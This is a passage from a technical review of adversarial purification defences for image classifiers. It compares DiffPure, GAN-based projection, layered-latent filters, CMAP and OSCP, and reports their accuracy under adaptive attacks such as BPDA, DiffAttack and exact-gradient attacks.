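where $\hat x$ is the cleaned image, $x$ the original, $\epsilon_a$ the perturbation, $\gamma$ a number that grows with $t^*$, and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ constants. This limit is lowest when $t^* = 0$, which means no filtering at all. It explains why too much noise ruins the picture, but it cannot show that a little noise helps.

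Defenders therefore choose $t^*$ by experiment. The best value was 0.15 for ImageNet and 0.4 to 0.5 for faces under a stronger attack, and on CIFAR-10 it also varied with the kind of attack. This makes $t^*$ hard to choose when the defender does not know which attack to expect.

DiffPure works on a noisy copy of the image, which has as many numbers as the original, instead of searching for a latent code of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, as GAN projection does. When the noise is weak, the output stays close to the input, whatever the picture shows. GAN projection has no setting that does this for every picture, because of its representation error. On clean CIFAR-10 images, classification accuracy was 89 percent after DiffPure. In the earlier tests by Lin's team, which used a different classifier, it was 66 percent after InvGAN and 44 percent after Defense-GAN.

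### The first comparison with GANs

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with other generative filters on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity faces. A classifier had to detect eyeglasses, and the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels. They attacked every filter with BPDA and used EoT to average over the filter's randomness. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Filter | Clean faces | Attacked faces |
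|---|---|---|
| NVAE, a layered autoencoder | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| StyleGAN2, code found by search | 97.8 | 10.8 |
| StyleGAN2, code found by encoder and search | 99.4 | 26.4 |
| StyleGAN2, code found by encoder alone | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| DiffPure, $t^* = 0.5$ | 93.8 | 90.6 |

The three filters that did best on clean faces gave the least protection, presumably because they also reproduced the perturbation. But using BPDA as the attack exaggerates this pattern, because BPDA is weak against filters that change images a lot, such as DiffPure.

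Du and colleagues later measured how weak the BPDA and EoT attack is. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels, DiffPure kept 86.1 percent accuracy against it, but only 41.8 percent against an attack that used exact gradients. The table is therefore little evidence of how large DiffPure's lead over the encoder-based StyleGAN2 filter is.

### Attacks on diffusion purification

To test DiffPure more strongly than BPDA could, Nie and colleagues needed gradients through the whole denoising process, but storing every step took too much memory. They used the *adjoint method*, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and stores almost nothing. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, run with these gradients, DiffPure kept 70.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.2 percent for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design trained without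 extra data.

DiffPure's lead was larger against attacks that the competing classifier had not been trained on. In a test with another classifier, adversarial training against small $L_\infty$ changes gave 19.2 percent accuracy under an $L_2$ attack and 4.8 percent under an attack that slightly bends the image. DiffPure's accuracy was 70.9 and 55.0 percent, respectively.

The adjoint gradients were approximate, because the computer solves both equations with small numerical errors. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, retested the defence with stronger attacks. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two re-evaluations that put the robustness of diffusion purification at 46.8 and 45.8 percent.

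DiffAttack, also from 2023, dealt with the memory problem by computing the gradient one segment at a time. *VideoPure* (2025) explains that DiffAttack also adds a reconstruction loss, which keeps the gradient from vanishing or exploding over the long chain of steps. The DiffAttack paper reported 46.9 percent accuracy for DiffPure under the attack. When Du and colleagues reran the attack and cleaned each attacked image 50 times, averaging the classifier's outputs, accuracy was 61.6 percent.

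They trace the difference to lucky errors. Suppose a randomised defence labels an image correctly 95 percent of the time, and an attacker tries 100 slightly different versions, once each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 99.4 percent, even if none of the versions is harmful. An attack that stops at the first error counts this as a success. Whether it should count depends on the system. Someone who can submit a picture to a website 100 times may be content with one lucky error, but someone altering a single road sign has fewer chances.

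The table lists results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, all with the same classifier design and changes of up to 8 levels. Each test used about 500 images, except possibly the one behind the figure from DiffAttack's designers.

| Attack | Accuracy (percent) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA and EoT | 81.4 | Nie and colleagues |
| AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 70.6 | Nie and colleagues |
| DiffAttack, original count | 46.9 | DiffAttack's designers |
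| DiffAttack, averaged over 50 runs | 61.6 | Du and colleagues |
| Exact gradients, averaged over 50 runs | 42.8 | Du and colleagues |

When attacks use exact gradients, DiffPure scores about 22 points below adversarial training instead of five points above it. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 levels and a ResNet-50 classifier, Du and colleagues measured 22 percent accuracy for DiffPure, compared with 40.9 percent in the original test. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had kept 37.9 percent under AutoAttack. The new ImageNet figure comes from only 100 images and could easily be off by eight points, but an error of that size would not restore DiffPure's lead.

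DiffPure held up much better under $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10. When the attack used exact gradients, its accuracy was 70.0 percent with one cleaning run per image and 77.7 percent when averaged over 50, compared with 78.6 percent in the original test. The weakness is therefore clearest for perturbations that change every pixel a little.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* cites a still lower estimate, 16.8 percent accuracy, from an evaluation in a *deterministic white-box* setting, in which the attacker also knows the random numbers that the filter will draw. Earlier results from Nie and colleagues had also suggested that some of the filter's protection comes from randomness. When they replaced their random denoising with a deterministic version, accuracy on clean images rose slightly, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6 to 39.9 percent.

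An attacker normally cannot predict fresh random numbers, so 16.8 percent is too pessimistic for most real systems. This randomness has a known distribution, unlike the accidental search errors that protected Defense-GAN, and a defender can measure its effect. But the gap shows that the diffusion model removes much less of a perturbation than the earlier scores suggested.

Such tests still require a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* used about 2,000 GPU hours on a learned stand-in for a diffusion filter, but the stand-in failed to produce useful gradients. A successful attack on 64 images took two days on two high-end GPUs and allowed clearly visible changes of up to 64 levels. It reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1 percent. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a newer diffusion filter, still uses adjoint gradients where exact ones require too much computation, so recent robustness figures may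 also be too high.

Attacks on face authentication try to make the system accept one person as another. *Iterative Window Mean Filter* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adaptive attack of this kind succeeded 99.4 percent of the time against DiffPure. The paper's own filter blurs the image by repeatedly choosing small windows at random and replacing all nine pixels in each with their average. A diffusion model then restores the face, much as ZIP does after its blur. Against this defense, the attack succeeded 77.4 percent of the time, which is still far too high for authentication.

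### Keeping the coarse codes and replacing the fine ones

Attacks such as DiffAttack led Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, to return to latent codes. They used StyleGAN2 and NVAE, which build a picture from several codes, the early ones for the overall layout and the later ones for details. NVAE had scored zero in Nie's test, where it copied the image together with the perturbation. Serez's team instead makes the model forget some of the image:

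1. Encode the image into $N$ codes, from coarse to fine.
2. Draw $N$ fresh codes at random, as if to generate a new picture.
3. Mix each encoded code with the fresh one at the same level:

$$z_i = (1 - a_i) \, z_i^{\text{encoded}} + a_i \, z_i^{\text{sampled}}$$

4. Decode the mixed codes and classify the resulting picture.

A weight $a_i$ of 0 keeps the original code, and a weight of 1 replaces it completely. The simplest rule raises the weights evenly, with $a_i = (i+1)/N$ when the levels are numbered from 0.

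With three codes, the weights are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Suppose that each code is a single number and that a perturbation shifts the coarse code by 0.03, the middle one by 0.3 and the fine one by 1.2. Using the same fresh codes for the clean and the altered image shows how much of each shift is left:

| Level | Clean image | Altered image | Fresh code | Weight | Clean, mixed | Altered, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
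| Coarse | 0.90 | 0.93 | −0.30 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2/3 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Fine | −0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The large shift in the fine code disappears, and the others shrink to 0.02 and 0.10. But the clean image's coarse code also moves, from 0.90 to 0.50, which is far more than the attacker moved it.

Serez and colleagues argue that this makes an attack difficult, because the attacker has to change the label by altering the coarse codes, which affect the whole picture, while making only faint changes to the pixels. But the coarse codes come from an encoder, a neural network that an attacker can fool. UnGANable exploited a similar weakness, using faint cloaks to make GAN inversion return a different person's face. In the example, if an attacker shifted the coarse code by 0.3, a shift of 0.2 would remain after mixing.

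They also tried learning the weights with Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning a few settings when each trial is slow. It tested 100 combinations and scored each by the classifier's accuracy on FGSM images. For recognising individual people, the learned weights rose from coarse to fine, as expected. For telling men from women, the method mostly kept the third, sixth and seventh of 18 codes and replaced the rest, so the cleaned picture could show a quite different person of the same gender. This does not harm gender classification, but it would make the cleaned picture useless for unlocking a phone.

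### How well the layered codes worked

The tests covered three tasks:

| Task | Generator and its training images | Codes | Image width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | StyleGAN2, CelebA-HQ | 18 | 256 |
| 100 identities | NVAE, CelebA | 24 | 64 |
| Four car types | StyleGAN2, LSUN Cars | 16 | 128 |

Serez and colleagues used StyleGAN2 for the two easier tasks because its encoders reconstruct images imperfectly. The tasks also use the kinds of images the generators were trained to generate, so the experiments do not test the method on varied photographs.

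The attacker knew the classifier and the filter, and looked for the smallest $L_2$ change that caused any wrong label. The two attacks were Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and moves the image towards it. Both attacks used EoT, averaging gradients over 32 runs of the filter, or fewer if memory ran out. Each experiment used 100 images, so a 50 percent success rate has a margin of error of about ten points.

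The comparison included two other autoencoder filters, A-VAE and ND-VAE, and TRADES, the form of adversarial training that the Robust Manifold Defense had competed with. On gender, TRADES was very strong and all the filters performed about equally. On identities and cars, ND-VAE was generally the best, with the layered codes close behind. ND-VAE learns from FGSM images paired with clean ones, so it needs training for each task, unlike the layered codes.

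The ranking on gender changed under AutoAttack, where TRADES failed on that task, while ND-VAE stayed ahead on the other two. The best versions of the layered filter also included a blur for gender and random noise for the other tasks, so mixing codes does not explain all of their performance.

The layered filter's main advantage is convenience: it adjusted between none and a few dozen parameters, compared with about a million for ND-VAE and about ten million for TRADES and A-VAE. To work on arbitrary photographs, it would need a layered generator trained on billions of images, and nobody had released one in 2024. GigaGAN came closest, but its trained model was unpublished. Broad diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion were already free to download, which helps explain why other teams used them instead.

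### Latent search with a consistency model

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, returned to the older idea of searching for a code that reproduces the image. They rejected GANs because the search often ended in blurred or unrecognisable pictures, and suggested that a GAN's short code cannot describe enough different images. An ordinary diffusion model would have needed many denoising steps for every step of the search, so they chose a *consistency model*, a relative of diffusion models that turns noise into a finished picture in one step and always produces the same picture from the same noise.

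Their method, CMAP, searches for ten noise inputs $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ at once by minimising

$$\frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \Big( \|f(z_i) - x\|_1 - \lambda \, \text{SSIM}(f(z_i), x) \Big) + \beta L_d$$

Here $f$ is the consistency model and $x$ is the incoming image. SSIM measures how similar two pictures are in structure, and $L_d$ penalises the ten inputs if their mean and spread differ from those of ordinary noise. After 200 steps on CIFAR-10, the classifier labels all ten pictures, and the majority label is the final prediction.

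A noise input for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers, as many as the image itself, so the model's range hardly restricts what it can reproduce. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a long search can end up copying the attacked image, including the perturbation. The protection therefore has to come instead from the penalty and from stopping the search in time. With a weak penalty, accuracy was 91.5 percent on clean images and 65.1 percent under a PGD attack. With a penalty five times as strong, it was 88.7 percent on clean images and 74.6 percent under attack.

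With a GAN in place of its consistency model, CMAP had a clean accuracy of only 45.8 percent on CIFAR-10. This supports the decision to drop GANs, though the team did not test StyleGAN-XL because its many codes are hard to optimise together. CMAP also worked with a variational autoencoder instead of a consistency model. Clean accuracy rose to 92.8 percent, and on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the autoencoder also did better under attack.

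On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels, CMAP kept 74.6 percent accuracy under PGD with EoT and 78.7 percent under AutoAttack. DiffPure scored 48.3 and 64.9 percent in the same tests. But the attacks used a shortened diffusion process as a stand-in for CMAP's search instead of differentiating through it. Zhang and colleagues argue that the search makes gradient attacks difficult, and the Defense-GAN paper had made the same argument.

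CMAP's accuracy under AutoAttack rose slightly, to 80.7 percent, when the permitted change doubled to 16 levels. This matches a warning sign on Athalye's list, so AutoAttack was probably missing CMAP's weaknesses.

They also designed an attack specifically for CMAP, which searches for noise inputs that produce pictures close to the original but with the wrong label. It reduced accuracy to 68 percent on CIFAR-10 and 47 percent on ImageNet-100. The ordinary PGD attack had reduced ImageNet-100 accuracy further, to 39.9 percent, so the special attack was not the strongest available. It also did not look for images whose neighbours are misclassified too, the step that finally defeated Defense-GAN.

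### One-step purifiers

CMAP generates an image in one step but still needs hundreds of search steps. Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024) eliminated the search in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*. Their filter, OSCP, encodes the image with Stable Diffusion's encoder, adds noise, removes it in one step and decodes the result. They trained the one-step model on images with both random and adversarial noise. An edge map of the input image guides the denoising step to preserve the shapes in the picture.

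OSCP took about 0.1 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with about 11 seconds for DiffPure on the same graphics processor. A 1,024-by-1,024-pixel face image took about 0.5 seconds.

The main result is 74.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4 levels. That attack seems to have targeted only the classifier. DiffPure scores 73.0 percent in the same table, but it scored 40.9 percent in Nie's own test, where the attack accounted for the filter.

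Lei and colleagues also ran Diff-PGD, an attack designed for diffusion filters, with ten steps and changes of up to 8 levels. OSCP kept more accuracy than DiffPure, with 59.0 versus 53.8 percent on a ResNet-50 classifier and 34.1 versus 16.6 percent on a vision transformer. But the attack was weak. An attack with exact gradients had reduced DiffPure to 22 percent with half the permitted change.

The OSCP paper leaves out EoT on the grounds that its one-step model is deterministic. However, the filter adds random noise before that step, so averaging could still help an attacker who cannot predict the noise. OSCP's speed may help attackers even more, because exact gradients through DiffPure take a lot of computation over many denoising steps, while OSCP has only one.

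### GAN and diffusion filters compared

In the most telling experiment on coverage, Du and colleagues cleaned CIFAR-10 images, which show animals and vehicles, with a diffusion model trained on pictures of food. Accuracy on clean images was still 82.8 percent. A GAN trained on food could only have returned pictures of food. Under attack with exact gradients, accuracy was 7.7 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for the same kind of diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and 37.9 percent for one trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures. A diffusion filter can therefore leave images unlike its training data almost intact, but it needs relevant training images to remove a perturbation.

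GANs leave out whole objects, as Bau's team found with people and fences, whereas diffusion filters mostly redraw texture, though the loss is still considerable. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Lei and colleagues measured a PSNR of 34.2 decibels for the attacked images and 24.1 for the versions cleaned by either DiffPure or OSCP. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 16 brightness levels, so cleaning changed the pictures about three times as much as the attack had. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) argues that existing diffusion filters damage image content more than they need to.

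Neither GANs nor diffusion models are inherently faster as image filters. Defense-GAN's search took 0.68 seconds for a 28-by-28-pixel digit, and DiffPure takes many seconds for a photograph. Filters that pass the image through a network once, such as Serez's layered codes or OSCP, avoid most of that time with either type of model.

Robustness is the hardest to compare because the attackers had different knowledge of the defenses. One comparison is still possible on CIFAR-10, where the GAN version of CMAP kept 40.8 percent accuracy on images altered to fool the classifier alone, and DiffPure kept 42.8 percent against exact gradients through the whole filter. The GAN did slightly worse even though its attacker ignored the filter, mainly because half of the clean images were already misclassified after filtering. On aligned faces, where GAN filters reduce clean accuracy much less, Nie's comparison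 relied on approximate gradients (BPDA), and an attack with exact gradients through both filters could change the result.
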